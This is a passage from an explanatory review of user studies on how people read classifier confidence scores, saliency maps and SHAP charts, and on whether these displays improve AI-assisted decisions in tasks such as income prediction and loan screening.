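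The ordinary scores in this game were unusually informative. Right answers scored between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so answers at 60% were always right and answers at 40% were always wrong, which isn't calibration in the usual sense. A player who accepted every answer scoring at least 45% would have judged about 91% of rounds correctly, the same as the control group. Players could learn that cutoff from the feedback alone, without knowing what 60% is supposed to mean. Users of a calibrated classifier would see some confident errors from the start, and might be less upset by five more.

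Some researchers think a deliberately inflated score could help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes did better when the score overstated the AI's confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the experiment did not study how people react to miscalibration over time.

### A score against a track record

Users may also know how accurate the classifier is overall. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a guess, saw a real classifier's prediction with its confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then rated from 0 to 1 how likely the classifier was to be right. About half saw only scores from 0.5 to 0.8, and the rest saw only scores from 0.8 to 1. The researchers told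 some participants that the classifier had been 60% accurate on earlier data and others that it had been 90% accurate. After 20 of the 40 profiles, everyone learned the classifier's accuracy so far, either 55% or 95%.

Higher scores raised people's belief that the prediction was right. Among people who saw the less accurate classifiers, this belief differed by 7.2 percentage points between the two score ranges in the first half, although the midpoints of those ranges were 25 points apart. The effect on the switch percentage was small and may have been zero. In the second half, higher scores still raised belief but had no detectable effect on switching or trust ratings. The accuracy people had observed affected all three measures, and higher observed accuracy raised the switch percentage by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

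The belief ratings are this experiment's closest measure of comprehension. They suggest that people took the score to be about whether the classifier was right, but this was written on the display, and people were asked for their ratings soon afterwards on the same scale from 0 to 1. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people partly anchored on the number they had just seen.

The profile experiment doesn't show that people ignore confidence scores once they know a classifier's accuracy. Nobody in it saw both high and low ranges, so the scores gave people less help in telling safe predictions from doubtful ones. In the puzzle experiment, each person saw both high and low labels, and the labels had a large effect. The scores in the profile experiment also weren't very informative, since the correlation between score and correctness was below 0.3 for three of the four classifiers. Every classifier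 was right on 16 of the last 20 profiles, so people who had seen 55% accuracy expected too little and those who had seen 95% expected too much.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) also rank performance as the most important influence on trust, but they report that accurate confidence leads to higher trust when performance drops.

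### What the percentage refers to

When a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it scores at 80% are correct. The score describes that whole group of predictions, called the reference class, but the display usually shows only "80%" and users have to guess the group. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) showed that people guess different reference classes for the same probability.

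Researchers asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The choices were rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only between a fifth and a third of the people in each European city did. Europeans most often picked it as the worst of the three and preferred "30% of the time". In their own words, some people said that three in ten meteorologists expect rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

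The exact shares depend on how the choices are phrased. In a 1980 survey in Oregon, mostly of college students, only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the region reading, but the other choices were longer and more carefully worded. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (correlation 0.2).

The misreadings barely affected behaviour. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast said 56% on average, those who thought the percentage referred to how long it would rain said 54%, and those who thought it referred to how much of the region would get rain said 51%. An experiment that recorded only umbrella use would have missed almost all of the misunderstanding. Experiments that record only whether people switch to a classifier's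 answer could miss misreadings of its confidence score in the same way.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found similar confusion about AI confidence when they interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them answers with labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between readings during the interview. The study can't show how common each reading is, because it had only eight participants, all under 30. Some of the readings also don't apply to a classifier, since a one-word label can't be 85% accurate in the way a paragraph can. But people using a classifier could easily make the same assumption that high confidence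 means the answer has been checked.

Reading a 30% chance of rain as "three in ten meteorologists expect rain" is wrong, but a similar reading is nearly right for a random forest. A random forest combines many decision trees, and its predicted probability is either the average of their outputs or the share of trees that vote for the class. This reading still doesn't tell the user how often the forest is right when 80% of its trees agree.

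### Frequencies, words and graphics

Frequencies can make the reference class clearer. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients on Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten people he prescribed it to had such a problem, his patients seemed less anxious. This is an anecdote, and the benefit came from naming the group. When asked to explain the rain forecast, many people offered "a 3 in 10 chance of rain tomorrow", which looks like a frequency but leaves the group just as unclear.

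Fregosi and colleagues used words for confidence because they are usually easier to interpret, and because researchers themselves disagreed about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes from decades of research that people attach very different numbers to the same word. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also often treat multiples of five as approximations, so they may take "65%" to mean "about 65%", and a machine's figures can suggest more precision than they have.

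Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, especially for medical questions. In the researchers' experiment, 5,151 people each rated one chatbot answer shown with a percentage, a high or low label, information about sources, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues measured impressions, which are weak evidence of what people understood or whether they would have acted on the answer.

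Doubt expressed in words can improve people's decisions when it accompanies the AI's actual errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves by an AI that placed puzzle pieces on someone's instructions. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, and a phrase of doubt to the moves they knew were wrong. People accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones, though the description accounts for some of that improvement. When the researchers instead placed the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, people deferred to the doubts but decided no better.

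Showing uncertainty as a graphic can also help. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people predicted income, credit or student grades. They decided more accurately when they saw a graphic of the classifier's uncertainty as well as its prediction, and a second experiment found similar results with several different graphics. Participants were told the right answer after every case, so they could have learned to use the graphic during the experiment. The researchers checked the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a single two-class prediction, this score is below 0.25 whenever the classifier favours the right class, so it mostly indicates which predictions were right.

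People may not understand a graphic that they have to decode without such feedback. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a forecasting tool were confused by its display of uncertainty despite a note on how to read it. One asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* warns that people with low numeracy may misread numerical probabilities, and Rechkemmer and Yin cite work by Suresh and colleagues suggesting that people's ability to adjust their trust to a confidence score may vary with their maths and logic skills. Better numeracy wouldn't have helped much with the rain forecast, though, because only a few people there made mistakes when converting 30% to 3 in 10, or to odds of 7 to 3 against rain.

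## Heat maps and class scores for an image classifier

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict an image classifier's output when different groups saw class scores, saliency maps, both or neither. An experiment needs all four conditions to separate the effect of a score from that of an attribution chart. Saliency maps helped slightly, and class scores made no detectable difference. But the experiment was small, and scores were unlikely to help under its conditions.

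### How the experiment worked

The classifier was VGG16, a convolutional neural network (a common type of network for images), which the researchers trained further to find 20 classes of object in photographs. One photograph can contain objects from several classes, so the network gives each class its own score between 0 and 1. Each class has its own threshold, so the network reports a horse, for example, if the horse score is above the horse threshold. The researchers didn't aim for the best accuracy because they wanted to see whether people could learn the network's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

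The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, saw the same 14 task images, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse", and predicted whether the network would report the animal in each. They earned £8, plus £0.50 for each correct prediction. They also saw 12 example photographs beside each task image, which the network represented similarly. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three.

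The researchers independently varied whether participants saw a saliency map and whether they saw a bar chart of class scores for each example, so about 16 people saw both, 16 saw only maps, 16 saw only scores and 16 saw neither. The maps used red for pixels that supported the class and blue for pixels that counted against it. In one map for "train", the red pixels followed the rails, which suggests that the network recognised trains partly by their tracks. The bar charts showed each example's ten highest class scores, with the thresholds marked. Nobody saw a map or a score for the task image itself.

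### What the maps changed

People who saw heat maps predicted 60.7% of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). This is less than one more correct prediction per 14 images. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 11 percentage points, so the true benefit could be negligible. Self-confidence was similar in all four groups, and the typical answer was "slightly confident".

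Even 60.7% is a poor result. The network was right on six of the 14 task images, missed the animal in four and reported an absent animal in four. Someone who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. Participants didn't know this, but the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples they saw.

Participants overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting outputs that would have been correct in 67.3% of cases when the network was correct in only 42.9%. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its outputs when it found an animal that was there (true positives). They did worse than guessing when it reported an animal that was absent (false positives, 46.9% predicted correctly) or missed an animal that was there (false negatives, 36.7%).

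The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, without explaining the difference. These figures fit the paper's other totals if they cover only the people who saw maps. On that assumption, the results for each group were:

| Task images | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network finds the animal (6 images) | 79% | 80% |
| Network reports an absent animal (4 images) | 45% | 49% |
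| Network misses the animal (4 images) | 30% | 44% |
| All 14 images | 55% | 61% |

Almost all of the benefit would then come from the network's errors, mainly its misses. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, similarly found that when people's task was to judge the AI, maps usually helped more with wrong predictions than with right ones. But Alqaraawi and colleagues' figure for misses rests on only four images, and they warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of output. They also thought that maps for missed animals were almost useless because they highlight very little.

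The maps had a much clearer effect on which features people thought the network used. For each task image, participants listed two or three features. The researchers separated features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, from general ones such as colour, background or image quality. The share that a map could highlight rose from 54.6% without maps to 83.9% with them. Scores had no detectable effect on this share.

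This doesn't show that people with maps understood the network more accurately, because the researchers counted what people mentioned but didn't measure whether the network relied on it. If poor lighting caused a miss, a map could not highlight the lighting and might lead people to blame the ears. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an earlier experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

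### Why the result for scores is weak evidence

The effect of class scores on predictions was not significant (p = .169), and there was no sign that scores and maps worked better or worse together (p = .807). These results don't rule out that scores help. The published statistics imply that people with and without scores differed by about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and an effect as large as the 5.6 points for maps is well within that range.

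With 32 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 8 points or larger, which is more than one task image in 14. Testing whether the benefit of scores depends on maps required comparing four groups of about 16, which raised that minimum to about 15 points.

The scores also appeared only on the examples. Participants already knew whether the network had classified each example correctly, so they mainly learned how far its score was from the threshold. In normal use, people see the confidence score for the case they are deciding about, and it can show that the case is doubtful. A simulation test can't easily include this use, because showing the task image's score and threshold would reveal the answer.

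The choice of task images made it harder still for scores to help. In pilot studies, people found it almost impossible to predict the network's output for images that scored close to the threshold, and easy for images with high scores. The researchers therefore chose images from the middle of the range, where they expected people's performance to vary most. This was sensible for testing maps, but it removed the largest differences in score between task images. With a wider range, people might have learned from the examples which kinds of photograph score high and are therefore easy to predict.

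### Reading a score from the colours

Printing the class score would be less necessary if people could judge it from a saliency map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar ability as part of 19 studies with 50 people each. Participants saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes, and had to pick the class the network had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't answer by recognising the object.

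One of the networks, BagNet, calculates each class score by adding up the values in that class's map. Participants therefore only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They would be right 25% of the time by guessing.

| Photographs and maps | Correct when the network was right | Correct when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, BagNet | 50% | 30% |
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 69% | 54% |
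| Everyday objects, BagNet | 47% | 34% |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 48% | 36% |

Grad-CAM, a popular method, highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a class. Its maps worked better for birds, but even there people often picked the wrong class. The colours in BagNet's heat maps contain all the information needed to calculate the score, yet people still couldn't reliably tell which of the four scores was highest, a task that printing the scores would have made trivial.

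In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, a tendency to accept a prediction once it comes with an explanation. But they had no comparison group without explanations, so the maps may not have caused people to believe so many incorrect predictions. They left one out because participants without class names or maps would have had nothing to base their answers on.

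The HIVE studies also tested networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the studies for hiding the activation values, which measure how strongly each part matched. This matters when comparing maps with scores, because people might do better with a map and its numbers than with either alone.

### Attaching scores to parts of the image

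In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) built an explanation that combines image regions with scores. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that, shown alone, led the network to give the class at least 90% of the probability it gave for the whole photograph. For one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each met this threshold.

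An ordinary saliency map can't show that any one of several regions is enough for the network to classify the image. Someone who sees a bright red patch will probably expect the score to fall if the patch is covered, but the score may hardly change if another region is enough. The researchers' structured attention graph starts with up to three sufficient regions. Below each one, it shows the same region with one patch removed and the probability the network then gives, and it repeats this as more patches are removed.

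In one experiment, 60 engineering students saw ten photographs, each with two versions that had different parts covered. They chose the version for which the network would give the original class a higher score, first without an explanation and then with a graph or one of two kinds of saliency map. With the graph, they got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. With the maps, they got 5.4 (I-GOS) and 5.3 (Grad-CAM), barely more than the 5 expected from guessing. Students with the graph were also more confident in their answers when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with maps were about equally confident either way.

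The graph had a large advantage in this test. It listed the network's scores for altered versions of the photograph, and the questions were about other altered versions of it. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. When Shitole and colleagues removed this feature for another 20 students, scores fell but were still higher than with either kind of map. The graph took longer to use than the maps.

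These results show that scores can help people predict a network's output when each score is tied to a change in the image. A single confidence score for the whole photograph doesn't show the effect of such a change. The experiment didn't test whether students could use what they had learned to predict the output for a new photograph, which was the task in the cat and horse experiment.

### Learning where to look and what to look for

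In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could apply what they had learned from maps to new images. Participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. The experiments had 1,150 participants in total, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but were unrelated to the network, to check whether any colourful picture would make people pay more attention.

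The researchers used three pairs of classes. The first network told huskies from wolves by their background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the average shares of correct predictions over the three tests, for two of the six methods:

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
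|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |

SmoothGrad was the only method that produced a significant benefit for both the dogs and the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the important part of the image is, but not which of its features matter. If a map highlights the background instead of the animal, a person can guess that the network relies on snow, but if it highlights the ears on both foxes, the person still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. Across the three pairs, maps tended to help less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

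People can also predict an image classifier's answer by recognising the object themselves, so it is hard to tell what they learned from a map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using wavy lines instead of photographs. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line had an added peak or valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. There was no real classifier, so the researchers knew what a correct map should show and could shift the highlighted stretch to make it less accurate.

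Two hundred graduates received 20 practice lines with feedback, then 20 test lines without feedback. The heat maps stayed visible throughout, unlike in the fox experiment.

| Overlap between the map and the true stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two most accurate kinds of map was inconclusive, but people clearly did worse with the two least accurate kinds than with fully correct maps. Even with fully correct maps, some people predicted most of the answers while others stayed close to guessing. This suggests that working out the rule is part of the difficulty, even when the map is perfect and the rule is simple. Baer and colleagues had no group without maps, so they measured how much worse people did with inaccurate maps, but not whether having a map helped.

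Their results also suggest that correct predictions in a simulation test don't prove that someone knows the rule. Some participants predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide, since these ratings were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct.

### What has changed since 2020

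Researchers now have much more evidence on saliency maps but haven't found a consistent benefit. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing a map with showing no explanation. Of these 47, 55% reported a benefit, 70% a null effect and 30% harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. None of the studies that asked people to predict the AI's output found a consistent benefit. Maps were most reliably useful for finding a bias, such as a network's reliance on the background.

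Researchers have made less progress on comparing maps with scores. The experiments with birds, foxes and wavy lines did not vary scores independently of maps, so they can't correct the weak result from 2020. Müller found that adding maps to confidence scores improved performance in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally worsened it. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more often with the AI's unconfident predictions and less often with its confident ones, which is the opposite of the effect confidence scores should have.

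About three-quarters of the studies in the review used VGG, ResNet or Inception, which are convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. Their results may not carry over to newer image classifiers, whose scores can be miscalibrated in a different direction, as Hekler and colleagues found.

Researchers still disagree about what saliency maps are for, according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues). In some recent simulation tests, people predict activity inside the network rather than its final answer. *VITAL* (2025) includes a survey in which people predict how covering part of an image changes the activity of specific parts of a network. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people worked out what an internal feature responded to, such as bare branches or water, and then marked how strongly it would respond in each of 16 patches of an image.

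## A confidence score against a SHAP chart in an income task

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people the classifier's confidence in the case they were deciding, which nobody saw in the cat and horse experiment. In a second, much smaller experiment, they showed people a SHAP chart instead. The task, as with the invented persons A and B, was to guess from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

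### The effect of the score on switching

The data describe 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Participants saw eight facts about each person: age, employer, education, marital status, occupation, ethnic background, gender and weekly working hours. (A follow-up experiment, *Why not both?* (2023), used the same eight.)

The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. The conditions differed in whether people saw the confidence score, whether they saw the classifier's answer before choosing between it and their own, and whether they had a fact about the person being classified that the classifier lacked. The score appeared as a frequency, "correct N times out of 10", which makes some of the misreadings Warren and colleagues found with bare percentages less likely.

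The researchers took equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands, so low-confidence predictions came up as often as high-confidence ones. People who saw the score switched to the classifier's answer more often than people who didn't (p = .035), and most of the increase came from cases where the score was above 80%. The clearest result of the experiment is that the effect of showing the score depended on how high it was, an interaction too large to plausibly be due to chance (F(4,256) = 15.8). If showing any number had made the classifier look more trustworthy, switching would have risen by a similar amount in every band.

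Zhang, Liao and Bellamy describe this as calibrating people's trust, meaning people trusted the classifier more when it was more likely to be right.

### Why the final answers were no better

Better-placed trust did not make the final answers more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the classifier was right 75% of the time, so there was room for improvement. (The 75% is what the sampling would lead one to expect. A calibrated classifier is right in about 55% of cases in the lowest band and 95% in the highest, and the average over all five is 75%.)

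Zhang, Liao and Bellamy attribute the result to people and the classifier failing on the same cases. A low score is a cue for users to rely on their own judgement, but this helps only if their judgement is better than the classifier's in those cases. If someone's age, job and education suggest different incomes, the user may be guessing too.

The table below shows how much this matters. The figures for people are invented, but they average 65%, as in the experiment.

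| Confidence band | Classifier right | People right, if their errors are unrelated to the band | People right, if they find the same cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 65% | 70% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Using whichever is better in each band | | 77% | 75% |

If people's errors are unrelated to the confidence band, they can reach 77% accuracy by trusting themselves in the lowest band and the classifier in the top three. If they find the same cases hard as the classifier does, they can't beat it in any band. Using the score then gets them to 75% at most, which they could also reach by accepting every answer without looking at the score.

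So shared errors can explain why the score didn't take people past 75%. They don't explain as well why it failed to bring people closer to 75%, since the extra switching happened where the classifier was usually right. One possible reason is that extra switching is worth very little. If people within a band are equally likely to switch whether the classifier is right or wrong, then

final accuracy = own accuracy + switch percentage × (classifier's accuracy − own accuracy)

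When people find the same cases hard as the classifier does, it is 15 points more accurate than they are in each of the top two bands. If the score raises the switch percentage in those bands from 50% to 75%, accuracy rises by a little under 4 points there and by 1.5 points over all five bands. With only 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, so the accuracy result is weaker evidence than the switching result.

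Zhang, Liao and Bellamy conclude that the benefit of a confidence score may depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the classifier lacks. Online participants who read the same facts as the classifier are unlikely to have such knowledge. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a later experiment with the same data, used the income task partly because it requires little expertise. A loan officer who has met the applicant is more likely to have it, and could be right in some of the cases that are hard for a classifier.

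Shared errors also occur outside census data. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares people's forecasts with those of language models in two collections, one with 7,383 human forecasts, and finds that the errors are positively correlated. The correlation reached 0.995 in one collection with one way of prompting the model. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts gave an average squared error of 0.154, the same as recalibrating the human forecasts alone.

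Some kinds of similarity between people and a classifier can help, though. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with help from an AI. The researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with people's self-confidence, and people tended to decide better when the alignment was closer. Decisions also improved when the researchers calibrated the AI's scores at different levels of people's self-confidence, not just on average.

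The average can mislead someone deciding whether to switch to the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, a person 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the classifier is right only 68% of the time, because the person's disagreement is evidence against it, but the display still shows 80%. Shared errors limit how well a person and a classifier could do together, but a score that accounts for the person's view may help them get closer to that limit.

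### Nine people with a SHAP chart

In the second experiment, nine people saw the classifier's answer with a SHAP chart instead of the confidence score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment: one that had seen the answer with the score, and a baseline group that had seen only the answer.

The people with charts switched to the classifier's prediction about equally often in every confidence band, from near chance to near certainty, and their switch percentage did not differ significantly from the baseline (p = .66).

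The researchers suggest that people check whether the top feature seems a sensible reason, without adding up the bars. Marriage is the longest bar for both A and B, so this check wouldn't distinguish a 91% prediction from a 55% one. Predictions would also rarely fail the check, because a classifier trained on real census records will often put something like marriage, education or working hours at the top, whether or not its answer is right for the person.

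Nine people are too few to show that charts have no effect. A comparison of two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. It would miss an effect as large as that of observed accuracy on switching in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment about two times in three. The flat pattern across bands is somewhat better evidence, because each person saw cases from all five bands and served as their own comparison, but it still comes from nine people, whom the researchers recruited separately from the other groups.

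Later experiments make the suggested reason more plausible. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to pick the profession of the person described in a short biography, with advice from a classifier. About half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. Across 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong, highlights reduced over-reliance when the decision was easy, meaning that people without help mostly agreed on the answer. The benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased over-reliance.

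A chart can help users spot an error if they already have a good idea of the answer, but people who get 35% of incomes wrong often don't have one. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues also describe a two-task experiment by Wang and Yin in which attribution charts improved reliance only in the task participants knew more about.

Charts may also do harm in the income task itself. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, cite a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which feature attributions tended to increase over-reliance when the classifier was wrong.

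Zhang, Liao and Bellamy never showed the chart and the score together, so they didn't test whether a chart helps people who already have a score or distracts them from it.

### Loans and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their own experiments, in which a classifier's advice came with both a confidence score and an explanation. In one, people accepted or rejected eight loan applications, and the classifier was 83% accurate on its test cases. In the other, people screened ten job applicants, and the classifier was about 78.5% accurate.

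The reanalysis covers 242 people. Some had a SHAP-style chart for each case, which Cau and Spano call a local explanation. The others had what they call a model-centric explanation, a rule or a summary of the classifier's behaviour. In the loan task this label is doubtful, because the method produced a separate if-then rule for each applicant. (Cau and Spano put 146 of the 242 people in the loan task and 96 in the job task. The original loan experiment had only 48 people per condition, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

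They first looked at 1,066 decisions in which the classifier was right. Their published coefficients imply roughly these rates of correct decisions:

| Classifier right | Rule or summary | SHAP-style chart |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

Confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy. A high confidence score multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8 (p < .001), while a SHAP chart multiplied them by about 1.5 (p = .030). There was no sign that the chart's effect depended on confidence (p = .73).

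When the classifier is right, however, a correct decision is the same thing as agreeing with it. Anyone who follows confident advice without thinking will look accurate in this table. The loan experiment also included cases where the classifier was wrong, and Cau and Spano report how many people agreed with it in each case. These are the averages over all the forms of advice they tested:

| Classifier's answer | Confidence | Number of cases | People who agreed |
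|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

People followed high scores even when the answer was wrong. They were right on about 52% of the applications, but would have been right on 62.5% if they had accepted all the classifier's answers. The score was a bad guide for the cases chosen, since two of the four high-confidence answers were wrong but only one of the four low-confidence answers was. Cau and Spano had included extra errors to see whether people would rely on the classifier too much.

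The score was also unusual. It was an entropy-based measure of uncertainty, and its low values ranged from 9% to 43%. Three out of four answers with low scores were correct, but a user who took the score for a predicted probability could reasonably have read "43%" to mean that the answer was probably wrong.

The reanalysis left out another group in the loan experiment, who saw the score without any explanation. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP charts to produce the most accurate decisions, but the effect did not meet their .01 threshold for significance (p = .035), and direct comparisons between the conditions found no differences. Participants nevertheless ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the information about the AI, which included its confidence. Yet they agreed with 84% of the high-confidence answers and 61% of the low-confidence ones. They ranked the information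 about the AI above the explanation only in the high-confidence cases.

Both research teams found that people rely on a classifier more when its confidence score is high, and neither found an effect of similar size for a SHAP chart. Their results for charts are harder to compare. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested a chart against no explanation, and the people who saw charts saw no score. In the reanalysis, Cau and Spano tested a chart against a rule or summary, and the classifier's advice always included a score. The advantage they found for charts could mean that charts persuade people to accept right answers, or that the rules and summaries discourage people from accepting them.

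### Need for cognition

Cau and Spano also asked whether the effect of a chart depends on the user's need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with six questions and divided people into low and high groups at the median. Their reanalysis covers 133 decisions in which the classifier was wrong and had low confidence. The coefficients imply that these shares of people copied the wrong answer:

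| Classifier wrong, low confidence | Rule or summary | SHAP-style chart |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition | 67% | 80% |

The text of the paper gives much lower figures, which fell from 28% to 11% in the low group and rose from 17% to 24% in the high group. These fit neither the coefficients nor the loan experiment, where 72% of people copied the one wrong answer with low confidence. In both versions, charts reduced over-reliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do.

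Cau and Spano suggest that a chart gives the low group something concrete to check, while the high group thinks harder about it and finds reasons to believe the classifier. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = .041), and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 25. All the loan decisions in this analysis also concern one application, so the result may depend heavily on how that applicant's chart looked.

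The original experiments found no such differences. In the loan task, need for cognition had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .78). In the job task, which Cau and Spano (2025) describe in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, neither the type of explanation nor need for cognition significantly affected accuracy or over-reliance. Participants in the job task had to request the explanations, so some decisions in the reanalysis may come from people who never opened the chart.

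## Adding SHAP charts to a confidence display

In *Why not both?*, Ioannis Papantonis and Vaishak Belle used a version of Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income task to test what charts add for people who already have a confidence score. Charts did not make people's decisions more accurate. Participants also took a test on how the classifier works. People who saw charts did much better on it than people who saw only predictions, while people who saw scores without charts did not do detectably better.

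### The displays and the test

The 112 participants were US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The published percentages imply that there were 28 in each of four groups. Each group saw everything the previous group saw, plus something new:

- The prediction group saw only the classifier's answer.
- The score group also saw its confidence score.
- The rates group also saw how often the classifier was right when it gave each answer: 91% of the time for "less than 100K dollars" and 59% for "more than 100K dollars".
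- The chart group also saw two SHAP charts, a local one for the person in question and a global one with each feature's average influence over everyone.

The facts about each person were the same as in the original task, but the researchers raised the threshold to $100,000 because US prices had roughly doubled since the 1994 census.

Participants practised on 12 cases and learned the true answer after each one. They then worked through 16 more without feedback. In each case they made a prediction, rated their self-confidence from 1 to 7, saw the display and gave a final answer. After each of the last 16 cases they also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had relied on the model, how well they understood how it made decisions and how much they trusted its prediction for that case.

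The researchers chose the cases so that difficulty for people was unrelated to difficulty for the classifier. In a quarter of the cases, people tend to feel sure and the classifier's score was above 80%. In another quarter, people tend to feel unsure and the score was below 65%. In the remaining half, either people or the classifier was confident, but not both. The classifier was right on 75% of the chosen cases, which gave people a better chance of improving on its answers than in the original task.

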